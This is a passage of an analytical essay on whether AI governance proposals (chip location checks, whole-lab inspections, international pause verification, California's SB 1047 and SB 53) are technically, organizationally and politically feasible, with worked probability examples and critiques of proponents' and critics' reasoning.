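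The Chip Security Act has changed from one version to the next. The May 2025 House bill was about location technology in the chip. A draft from that July, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have had the Commerce Department issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, Commerce would choose among several mechanisms, including ping-based checks and periodic on-site audits, and exporters would have to use its choice within a year of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticizes this list of mechanisms.

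The committee's text also makes feasibility part of the legal standard. It requires reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This weakens the trade group's objection, because Commerce could choose audits if pinging were infeasible. But it also weakens the bill, which, read literally, wouldn't oblige anyone to adopt a better technique that engineers finished six months after enactment.

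With so many versions in circulation, three experts can all truthfully call location checks feasible while meaning different proposals. An engineer at Nvidia may say that chips can report their location, meaning through software that willing customers install. An export official may say that the government could run the checks, meaning a yearly inventory that companies fill in themselves. A senator may say that Congress will adopt them, meaning a bill that lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Even together, these answers don't show that any one version, such as a tamper-resistant ping system, could be built, staffed and passed into law.

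### Multiplying the probabilities

For one version, judged by one standard and one date, the probability of overall success is

P(success) = P(built) × P(operated, if built) × P(adopted, if both)

The three factors correspond to technical, organizational and political feasibility, and the second and third are conditional. P(adopted, if both) is the chance of adoption if the mechanism works and someone is ready to run it, which may be quite different from the chance today.

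The figures below are invented. The light version is software that cannot disable the chip, and the strict version is a hardened design with an expiring licence. The strict version scores higher on operation because a smuggled chip would shut itself down, so fewer investigators would have to track it down.

| | Built | Operated, if built | Adopted, if both | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light version | 95% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
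| Strict version | 60% | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Best figure from each column | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

The 68% in the last row combines the light version's easy engineering and popularity with the strict version's low demand for staff, and no one could build a system with all three. This mistake is easy to make, even with good evidence for each figure, when the engineering estimate comes from a product demonstration, the staffing estimate from a paper on expiring licences and the political estimate from a vote count on the Chip Security Act.

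The 30% and the 5% aren't comparable either unless both versions have to meet the same standard. Suppose the light version's 95% meant only that the software would work for willing customers. If the mechanism instead had to detect half of all diverted chips, the light version might have a 30% chance of meeting that standard, and its overall chance would fall to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 10%. It would still be ahead of the strict version's 5%, but by much less.

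Multiplying overall probabilities also gives the wrong answer when one outcome depends on another. In an example that leaves operation aside, a mechanism has a 50% chance of being finished. Legislators are 60% likely to adopt it if it is finished and they have seen it work, and 10% likely if it isn't finished. Their overall chance of adopting it is then 35%. Multiplying 50% by 35% gives 17.5%, but the chance that it is both finished and adopted is 50% × 60%, or 30%.

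The same error can also make the estimate too high. If the finished design is alarming, legislators might be 20% likely to adopt it once they have seen it, but 50% likely to mandate it while it is still an idea. The overall chance of adoption is again 35%, and multiplying the overall chances for engineering and politics again gives 17.5%, but the true figure is 10%. Two proposals with the same overall chances for engineering and politics can therefore differ by a factor of three in how likely they are to succeed.

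### How each answer changes the others

A working mechanism can make an agreement more likely, because governments are more willing to make promises to each other if they can check that the promises are kept. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification could help bring about AI agreements, as it has for earlier agreements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a domestic version of the argument. It says that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. Reliable checks would let BIS approve more sales safely. If so, chipmakers have a commercial reason to support the checks.

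The fund is campaigning for the bill, and its argument depends on BIS trusting the checks enough to relax its export controls. Voluntary software probably wouldn't earn that trust. A hardened design might, but it would also cost more and worry buyers more, which could drive some of them away.

Politics also influences engineering. The Decoder reports that Nvidia developed its location software in response to demands from US policymakers. The company then announced its requirement for neoclouds three days before Huang's Senate hearing, though the timing doesn't prove that the hearing was the reason. It fits a pattern in which engineers already had much of the technology and pressure from Congress got it into use. By the time of Foster's first plan in 2025, independent experts had already told Reuters that the means to track chips were readily available.

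Political will helps close some gaps more than others. With enough of it, a legislature can fund tamper-resistant circuits and investigators' salaries, and require reluctant firms to assign engineers to the work. But it can't shorten every delay. If the hardened design takes two to four years, a law with a one-year deadline will produce a simpler design, even if it passes by a large majority.

When technology is missing, physical access can often replace it. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections of data centres could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no secret keys or new circuits, and it would work for chips already in use.

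Inspectors can detect smuggling without checking every machine. Suppose a data centre should hold 1,000 servers, but the operator has secretly sent 100 of them to China. If inspectors pick 20 serial numbers at random and ask to see those servers, the chance that all 20 are there is about 0.9^20, or 12%, so they would catch the operator about 88% of the time by checking 2% of the machines.

That result depends on the operator not expecting the audit. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, points out that the House committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. With a month's notice, the operator in the example might borrow replacement servers or forge some labels, and the 88% would mean little. This is a good objection, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

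Replacing technology with inspections therefore makes the engineering easier but the organizational and political questions harder, since inspectors need training and permission to arrive unannounced. Conversely, a chip that answers timing checks reveals only its general location and needs no visitors, so a country that would never admit foreign inspectors might accept the chip. Negotiators can therefore look for a mix that both sides can tolerate, such as remote checks for most sites and a few surprise visits each year to confirm that the keys are still in the chips.

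Buyers and governments may reject an intrusive design, which can weaken the mechanism. China's cybersecurity agency was questioning Nvidia about backdoors even before the company announced its optional software in December 2025, so a compulsory device would probably meet more suspicion. If the possibility of remote disablement led buyers in other countries to switch to Chinese chips, the tracking system would cover a smaller share of the world's compute, even if it worked perfectly on the chips that carried it. Engineers who add a security feature should ask how many buyers it will drive away, which may be none if buyers have no good alternative.

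### Whether the three senses are still distinct

Someone might object that if political support can get the engineering funded, and good engineering can win political support, then the only question is whether people want the scheme enough.

The objection treats questions that depend on one another as if they were the same question. A person's diet affects their health, but a doctor can still ask about each separately. In the formula, "the chance of adoption if the mechanism is built" makes sense only if adoption and building are separate events. The dependence also has limits, since even a unanimous Senate couldn't make signals travel faster through fibre or undo the theft of a chip's key.

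The history of location checks also shows that the three answers can differ and can change separately. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia's staff thought the measures were technically possible while the company's trade association was opposing the bill. Then, in the autumn of 2026, political support grew quickly. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes an outburst of anger at Nvidia from both parties in Congress. The timing method had not changed, and nothing suggests that BIS had gained the staff to follow up thousands of alerts.

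The objection is partly right about standards. Whether location checks are technically feasible depends on how accurate and secure they have to be, and engineers can't set those requirements alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants officials to be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to. An accuracy of 20 miles would usually be enough for that, but not for a treaty that limited the number of chips in each building. Choosing between those aims is a political decision. Once someone has made it, laboratory tests can determine whether a given chip can meet the standard, and the result doesn't depend on political support.

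## How proponents move from "it can be built" to "it can be done"

Supporters of an AI governance proposal often have good evidence that its mechanism would work. The trouble starts when they draw a conclusion about the whole proposal:

1. Engineers can build the mechanism.
2. So the proposal is feasible.
3. So only political will is missing.

Line 3 holds only if the proposal is also organizationally feasible, and concluding from line 3 that the proposal can be done requires the further premise that it is politically feasible. In terms of the formula used for location checks, proponents estimate P(built), assume that P(operated, if built) is 100%, and give no estimate of P(adopted, if both).

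### "Just a question of political will"

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) make this argument about inspectors instead of devices. They propose "whole-lab inspection" in reply to sceptics who think a slowdown agreed between the United States and China must wait for years of research on secure chips. Each country would send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code, see what the chips were doing, and question employees. Choussat and Khoja call verification by low-tech methods "completely feasible" and conclude that a global slowdown is "just a question of political will".

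Choussat and Khoja give the sceptics a good reply: AI companies already log experiments and record much of what their employees do, so inspectors could start without any new invention. They also say the political will might appear because mass unemployment or an out-of-control AI system would hurt both countries, whichever one built the AI. They add that companies' secrets are already so easy to steal that admitting inspectors would give away little more.

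They say much less about who the inspectors would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the two countries has five leading companies with 2,000 employees each, and that one inspector can follow the work of 50 employees. The scheme then needs 400 inspectors, a small number for two large governments. But each inspector has to understand frontier AI research, read the other country's language and turn down a better-paid job at a company like the ones they inspect. Inspectors also need a written rule for telling forbidden research from permitted research. AI agents could read most of the logs, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, though inspectors would have reason to distrust an agent that belonged to the company. All this work would still have to be done after both presidents had agreed to the scheme.

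"Completely feasible" is too strong on technical grounds as well, because inspectors inside known companies can't see chips held elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for, and sales records may not show where those chips are.

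Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The inspections are encouraging evidence of what rivals will accept, but the agreement took a long time to reach. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Some of that time probably passed because a government lacked the will to agree, and some because the negotiators had a lot to settle.

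"Political will" often means whatever is still missing once the engineering is done. In that sense, any scheme that can be built lacks only political will, however unlikely it is, so the claim is uninformative. Every country could disband its army next year, for example, if it had the political will. Scher and Thiergart define the phrase more narrowly, as "committed support from key decision-makers". By that definition, the claim that only political will is missing can be false, because leaders on both sides might be fully committed and still lack inspectors, a ratified treaty or confidence that the other side would comply. Scher and Thiergart also say that political will isn't sufficient for coordination, because a country might break its promises.

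Some advocates try to supply the missing premises. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, treats political feasibility and technical enforceability separately. It cites polls in which almost 70% of people support a pause as evidence of political feasibility, and points to the handful of firms that supply advanced chips as evidence that a pause could be enforced. The polls are some evidence that voters wouldn't punish a government for pausing, but governments often decline to adopt popular policies. PauseAI says little about who would run a pause, beyond naming the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

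The annotated draft treaty covers operation in more detail. It would create an agency with seven technical and administrative divisions, a budget paid by member states, and a 15-member council that could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. The draft is meant as an illustration, written by people who say they aren't policymakers or well versed in international law. A design like this is a sensible first step towards supplying the missing organizational premise, though it doesn't show that anyone could recruit the staff. It also affects political feasibility, since eight council members could send inspectors into an American data centre over American objections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that starts with only the United States and China, which those two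 governments might find easier to accept.

### What Scher and Thiergart's ratings measure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is much more careful than the slogan about political will. Scher and Thiergart wrote it in November 2024 and posted it to a research archive in June 2025. They rate dozens of mechanisms and estimate how long each would take to design and put in place:

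- *High* means that they know of no major technological hurdle.
- *Medium* means that the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.
- *Low* means that the mechanism is either particularly intractable politically or a very difficult technological project.

Scher and Thiergart assume in all their ratings that there is political will like that of the United States after 11 September 2001, "but globally". They accept that many mechanisms would take thousands of people to implement, but assume that this is easy once the will and the technology exist. They describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and say they have low confidence in most of them.

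Assuming that implementation is easy removes organizational feasibility from the ratings almost entirely. The assumption has some basis, because a determined government can fill jobs quickly. After the 2001 attacks, the United States hired tens of thousands of airport screeners in about a year. But screeners need only weeks of training, whereas recognising a disguised training run takes years of experience. Each mechanism is also rated separately, but developing ten Medium mechanisms at once could occupy up to 2,000 experts, many of whom would need the same rare skills.

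High and Medium are defined by technology alone, while Low can refer to technology or politics. Some individual ratings don't fit even those definitions:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty, according to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting military factories for new kinds of weapon | High, 2–4 years | Political will and loss of privacy |
| Letting inspectors review AI developers' code | Medium, 1–2 years | Access and secrecy, since it is "not particularly difficult, technically" |
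| Blocking the chip operations used in training | Low, 2–15 years | Engineering, which may prove impossible |
| Spotting large training runs by the number of chips in use | Low, under 1 year | A government could split one large job into many small ones |

Putting foreign inspectors in weapons factories gets the top rating, although few requests would be harder for a government to accept. Reviewing code gets a lower rating, even though it seems to need no innovation and is close to what Choussat and Khoja call completely feasible. Counting the chips in use is quick to set up and not especially controversial, so its Low rating must reflect the fact that it wouldn't catch a cheating state, but the definition of Low doesn't mention effectiveness. A few inconsistent ratings are no surprise in estimates made this quickly, but a reader who sees only "Low" can't tell whether the remedy is research,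 diplomacy or a different mechanism.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many international AI agreements is "likely feasible", even if governments need it very soon. They also write that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research first. Both statements can be true because, in their view, physical access can often replace missing technology. If governments wanted verification next year, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors and cameras.

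The optimistic conclusion therefore applies to the version that requires the most from institutions and governments. Scher and Thiergart are also less optimistic about some goals than others. They say it is difficult overall to verify that known data centres aren't carrying out a large training run, partly because AI developers are learning to spread training across many sites.

### Remote disablement in Ansari's table

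*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's study of 20 hardware mechanisms, similarly mixes technical and political feasibility in one entry of its summary table. The table lists remote disablement once among mechanisms that require research and development, and again among speculative ones, with "political feasibility" in brackets. "Speculative" otherwise describes the technology, but in this entry it means that many countries would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers.

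The label in brackets shows the change of meaning in the table, but a count of speculative mechanisms would hide it. The table also applies the political test only to remote disablement. Hardware off-switches are listed once, as requiring research, though Ansari describes remote disablement as a variant of the same idea and a government that objected to one would probably object to the other. Physical inspection is listed as "currently deployable", with no second entry for countries that would turn inspectors away. A reader could easily conclude that remote disablement is the only one of the 20 mechanisms with a serious political problem.

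Ansari writes in the paper's discussion of sovereignty that the strongest mechanisms raise the most severe political objections, and that better engineering alone can't resolve them. Ansari also quotes the designers of FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure for AI chips, who say that fully automatic compliance checks on the device are "unlikely to be feasible", partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They are nonetheless confident that some variant of FlexHEG is technically feasible. Quoting only one of these judgements, without saying which kind of feasibility it concerns, can make FlexHEG seem either nearly ready or hopeless.

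### How conditions get lost

Scher and Thiergart state their assumptions openly, but in different places. The comparison with 2001 is in both the main text and the appendix. The definitions of High, Medium and Low, the assumption of easy implementation and the admission of low confidence are in the appendix, which begins on page 64. The executive summary calls the estimates "rough" and says, accurately, that the report assumes substantial political will, but it gives little idea of how much.

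In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a shorter account of its own researchers' work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves out the rating scale, the comparison with 2001 and the low confidence. It substitutes a milder condition, saying that verification seems possible if states can "pull together and commit to an international agreement". The *Summary* doesn't misrepresent the ratings, because it omits them too, and it keeps the warning that inspections need access to data centres. But it doesn't tell readers that the original estimates assumed an emergency response by the whole world.

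The move from "it can be built" to "it can be done" is clearer at the end of a chain of citations that starts with the same paper. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, takes many of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart but not their ratings or the assumption about political will. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote it, assess only technical feasibility, warn that other problems "may bind earlier than technical limits", and leave open who would operate the controls. They find that outsiders could detect most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) if nobody deliberately concealed them. With concealment, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

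Koopmanschap and Barten announced the paper that month in a blog post, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026). The post opens with a disagreement between people who think a pause "merely depends on political will" and people who think nobody can ever stop technological progress, and suggests the truth may lie in between. It then says a pause "seems enforceable" as long as training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The post leaves out the legal, commercial, sovereignty and institutional conditions, and so presents a study of whether outsiders could find large data centres as an answer to whether governments could enforce a pause. It does mention that concealment may raise the 10,000 figure, but one commenter thought this too mild and quoted the paper's sentence about 100,000.

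The chain also fails to specify which pause the 10,000-chip figure applies to. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of capacity would pass that limit in 29 days. According to the post, enforcement becomes possible at 10,000 chips, ten times as many. Tracking every new chip might stop anyone from secretly assembling 1,000 of them, but the 10,000 figure doesn't show that this ban could be enforced.

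Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. Scher's 2024 paper with Thiergart used the size of training runs as one of three illustrative goals. Someone who cites it to show that governments could verify a complete halt is therefore going beyond its scope as well as leaving out its assumptions.

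Repeating a finding without its assumptions does more damage when those assumptions are optimistic than when they are pessimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics of verification. A positive finding from such a study will usually still hold when repeated without its assumptions, because the real situation is probably no worse than the assumed one. But a finding that depends on a worldwide emergency response is likely to be false in ordinary conditions.

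### When a conditional study is enough

Technical feasibility is worth assessing separately from political support. An engineer can say that a bridge would carry heavy lorries without predicting that the town council will pay for it, and the council would learn less if the engineer lowered the estimate to reflect its reluctance. If Scher and Thiergart had marked down every mechanism that governments dislike today, their ratings wouldn't show which mechanisms need more research, and an election could have made the ratings out of date.

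Research also has to begin before politicians ask for the results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that FlexHEG would take two to five years, and that a data centre that both sides trust to rerun each other's training jobs would take one to six. They warn that there may not be enough time if governments begin only after a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues also want measures ready when world leaders decide to act, though they say the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

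Preparing for an unlikely opportunity can be worthwhile. Suppose a research programme costs $50 million and there is a 10% chance of a political opening while its results are still useful. If a finished mechanism would raise the chance of agreement during that opening from 20% to 50%, the programme raises the overall chance of agreement by 3 percentage points. That justifies the cost if an agreement would be worth more than about $1.7 billion, even though one will probably never happen.

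Such research helped bring a nuclear testing agreement into force. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, takes nuclear verification as a model. The United States began Project Vela in 1959 to learn how to detect nuclear tests. The 1963 test ban treaty covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force. The Cold War was also ending, so the measurements were probably not the only reason, but they dealt with a real objection.

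Amodo, which has a commercial interest in this research, argues only that the work should be done now so that governments can use verification if they decide to pace AI development. It is testing a system that reruns AI jobs to check what a developer has declared. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running chips in a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both the failures and the successes. Neither Amodo's argument nor the two firms' testing depends on a forecast that the United States and China will reach a deal.

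The defence therefore supports the conclusion that someone should fund research, or that governments couldn't fairly reject a treaty on the ground that verification is impossible. It doesn't show that a treaty is ready, because the study assumed the consent and staff that a treaty would need. A study that treats implementation as easy also can't be evidence that it will be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in any detail, and that this makes feasibility harder to judge.

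The defence is also weaker when people use conditional ratings to choose between mechanisms. These ratings assume that political will is almost unlimited, so they favour the mechanisms that need the most of it. An inspection scheme might have a 90% chance of working with that much political will and a 5% chance in ordinary politics, while a less intrusive chip had chances of 60% and 20%. A government that expects ordinary politics should fund the chip, but the conditional rating would rank inspections first.

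Even doing the research first can depend on the political will that is supposed to come later. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could produce minimal versions of many mechanisms in months and sturdier ones in a few years, but only if a national government made the work a priority. A small firm or charity starting today without that backing would probably take longer. The technical requirements may also change in the meantime. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

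## How critics move from "they will not agree" to "it is impossible"

A proposal needs all three kinds of feasibility, so a critic has an easier job than a proponent. The proponent has to establish all three, while the critic only has to show that one of them fails:

1. A proposal succeeds only if it is technically, organizationally and politically feasible.
2. This version needs China's consent, and China will not give it before 2030.
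3. So this version will not succeed before 2030.

The argument is valid. A proposal that needs China's agreement can't be more likely to succeed than China is to agree. If there is a 3% chance that China agrees by 2030, the proposal has at most a 3% chance of succeeding by then, even with perfect chips and plenty of inspectors. Better engineering therefore answers the argument only if it would make China more likely to agree.

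Line 3 covers only one version of the agreement and one date, but critics often conclude more from it. It doesn't show that China will still refuse in 2035. It also doesn't show that the agreement would be impossible to verify, since a government can refuse terms that inspectors could easily check. And China might accept a narrower version, such as an exchange of reports on AI accidents.

### Koonin's three premises

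Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, sets out a detailed version of the critics' case in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He argues that any attempt to constrain AI development worldwide faces three "hard constraints": nobody can verify compliance, states follow their own interests, and AI is too beneficial for restraint to last. He doesn't think these constraints make all governance impossible, and he recommends several policies he considers achievable. But philosophers use "hard constraint" for things like laws of nature, and only the first of Koonin's three, the claim about verification, could come close to that.

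Verification is mainly a technical matter. Koonin points out that nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and fissile material, and that companies can screen orders for dangerous DNA. He thinks there is "nothing equivalent" for AI, and says training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather.

He is right that people can copy a finished model without leaving any outward sign. Training is easier to detect, as Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe showed, and so are very large AI facilities, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. These results contradict the claim that inspectors would have nothing to look for. They don't show that anyone could verify a treaty, because concealment makes both training and large facilities harder to find.

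Koonin also writes that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". Whether that is true depends on what the actor wants to develop. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40% of capacity. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, and finishing within 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

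A cloud company would notice a customer like that, which gives a regulator a place to check. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have made use of this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), operators of large computing clusters would have had to record such a customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down the computers involved.

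Koonin's claim is much closer to the truth for someone altering a model that another company has already released. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper to reach also supports his claim. But Koonin says he is writing about the large-scale training that produces the next generation of models, and cheap changes to existing models are not evidence about that.

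The argument from **self-interest** concerns political feasibility. Koonin argues that countries comply with agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. He cites climate agreements that fell far short of their aims, repeated violations of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and export controls that buyers evaded through third countries. He expects the temptation to cheat will grow because AI also brings military power.

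This record is good evidence that an AI agreement requiring large sacrifices would be hard to maintain, but it is not evidence that one would achieve nothing, because some of Koonin's own examples partly worked. He says that nuclear nonproliferation slowed the spread of weapons, and he recommends narrow AI agreements modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". His rule that countries comply only when they give up little is also hard to test unless someone estimates the sacrifice beforehand. If people assume that any country that complied gave up little, no case can count against the rule.

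The argument about self-interest relies partly on the one about verification, since Koonin says authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional because nobody could check it. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats in secret and loses 30 if it is caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%, so even mediocre inspections could deter it. If the gain were 300, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught were above about 91%. Better detection therefore weakens Koonin's argument, but his point about military power is a reason to think detection would have to be very good.

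The wide benefits of AI also affect political feasibility, particularly whether a government would keep to an agreement after signing it. Koonin expects oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers to oppose restraint, and concludes that the politics of restraint are "probably unsustainable". His forecast is reasonable and suitably cautious.

However, most of these people benefit from using AI. A limit on training more capable models wouldn't switch off a hospital's diagnostic software, though it would delay better versions. Koonin argues that public opposition to AI creates little support for limiting development, because people mostly oppose how AI is used. By the same reasoning, those who benefit from using AI might not fight hard against a limit on development. The polls that PauseAI cites are also evidence against his argument, although support could fall once people saw what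 they lost in a pause.

### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin, in turn, accuses other people of treating "regulate AI" as a single project, so that the feasibility of regulating how people use AI, for example in hiring and lending, makes it seem feasible to regulate development too. This would be a mistake, because a working rule on hiring software in Colorado is no evidence that anyone could limit training runs in China. But Koonin doesn't quote anyone who argues this way, so it is hard to know how common the mistake is.

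The division between use and development also leaves out an important kind of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of such risks from using their models internally, which can include models they haven't released. SB 53 is in force and regulates developers, but it doesn't limit what they may train.

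The more useful distinction is between requiring developers in one jurisdiction to disclose what they are doing and controlling what developers do everywhere. Koonin relies on it when he recommends requiring American developers to document their models' capabilities and safety tests for a government body. But a reader who remembers only that regulating use is feasible and regulating development isn't would reject laws that Koonin might accept.

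### Unlikely becomes impossible

Koonin's paper first describes the domestic politics of restraint as "probably unsustainable", then claims that verification problems and self-interest make a comprehensive treaty "futile". The two judgements concern different obstacles, but the evidence for the second is also mostly a record of agreements that eroded or that some parties broke. Such a record can show that a treaty is unlikely to succeed, but not that attempting one is futile.

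The difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" grows with time. If a treaty had a 5% chance of adoption each year, and the years were independent, it would have about a 40% chance over ten years. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same leaders and interests often persist from year to year, but a serious accident could suddenly raise the chance of adoption. A critic who says "under 5% before 2030" instead of "impossible" leaves room for these possibilities.

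### Imperfect becomes useless

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Opponents called this impossible or said it would destroy open-source AI, in which developers publish models for anyone to download and modify. Whether they were right depended on the draft, because the legislature changed the definition of "full shutdown" several times.

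| Text in 2024 | What a developer had to be able to shut down | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, if "a person" means anyone |
| By mid-June | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except those obtained under a standard licence | Apparently excluded |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that the developer controls | Unclear |
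| Late August | Training, and models and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded |

The critics were right if the April text is read broadly. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, notes that people had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 model more than eight million times in a month. No developer could recall all those files. But the bill's drafters may never have meant to require that. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the next amendment, which excluded models released under standard licences, only clarified the original intention.

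The California Chamber of Commerce found the new wording hard to interpret, so the Assembly committee rewrote it. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch. But the June text applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to "a covered model".

In August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem* that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that might be deleted. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement didn't apply once a model had left its developer's control. Brookings considers it ambiguous whether Li misrepresented the bill, because the June wording didn't explicitly limit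 the requirement to models the developer controlled. The text that the legislature passed at the end of August added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model".

Li and Brooks made opposite assumptions about the technology. Li feared that a switch would work on downloaded copies, while Brooks said that nobody could make one that did. Critics could combine the two objections by arguing that a switch that reached downloaded copies would be harmful if developers could build it, and that a legal duty to build it would be unfair if they couldn't. But that argument applies only to versions of the bill that covered downloaded copies, and the final version didn't.

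Some critics kept raising the objection anyway. In September the law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies would find it "essentially impossible" to ensure that an off switch worked, although he granted that amendments had reduced the harm to them. By then, the bill required a switch only for models the developer controlled, and a company can stop a model on its own servers.

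That switch couldn't have stopped a dangerous model after its release to the public, but it would still have been of some use. Suppose seven of ten frontier models run only on computers their developers control, and the other three are open. The requirement would cover the seven for as long as nobody stole them, and the other three until their release. Whether this is enough to justify the law is a question about effectiveness, and depends on which models are likely to be dangerous and when.

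Critics also judged the bill's safety tests by a stricter standard than it set. Brookings recounts that Caltech researchers called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would cause a catastrophe. They were right, but the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty. The legislature later replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries.

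Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove as dangerous. This concern is fair if the law would have made people less cautious, but the veto left smaller models unregulated too.

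*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) discusses this kind of comparison using the economist Harold Demsetz's idea of the "nirvana approach". People who take this approach compare a real arrangement with an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. Zhang mainly criticizes people who propose regulation, such as those who compare AI with a world without risks. The same criticism applies to opponents who compare a law with a perfect law when the actual alternative is no such law.

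Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Newsom therefore accepted partial coverage in a law that required less of companies. The two decisions could still be consistent, because a gap in coverage may matter more when a law is more burdensome.

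SB 53 did not revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July 2025 a committee proposed that developers should only have to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not make them keep that ability. The enacted law requires neither the ability nor the disclosure. This is some evidence about which provisions California's politicians would accept, but it is not evidence about whether a company can switch off its own servers.

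### Undesirable becomes infeasible

An objection to a rule's effects can easily become a claim about what is possible. NetChoice, a technology trade group, wrote that SB 1047's kill switches "would mean that no one would develop open-source AI", because competitors could shut down one another's work. Discouraging open-source development would have been a serious drawback, but California could still have enforced the rule. The bill's final text also gave control of the switch to the developer, not its competitors.

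Dean Ball makes a more careful argument in *SB 1047 is Amended*, where he says the bill's liability provisions would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" at the future frontier. A company that accepts the risk of a lawsuit can still publish its model, so the obstacle is a cost. A company that expected to gain $30 million from publishing would keep the model private if it expected to lose $50 million in court, but would publish if it expected to lose $20 million.

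The size of that cost matters to legislators, who can reduce it by capping damages or raising the standard of proof, or decide that the risk of a catastrophe justifies the cost. Calling open release impossible makes this choice harder to see. Amodei at least separates his two objections to a pause, that it is infeasible and that it is undesirable.

### "We won't" becomes "we can't"

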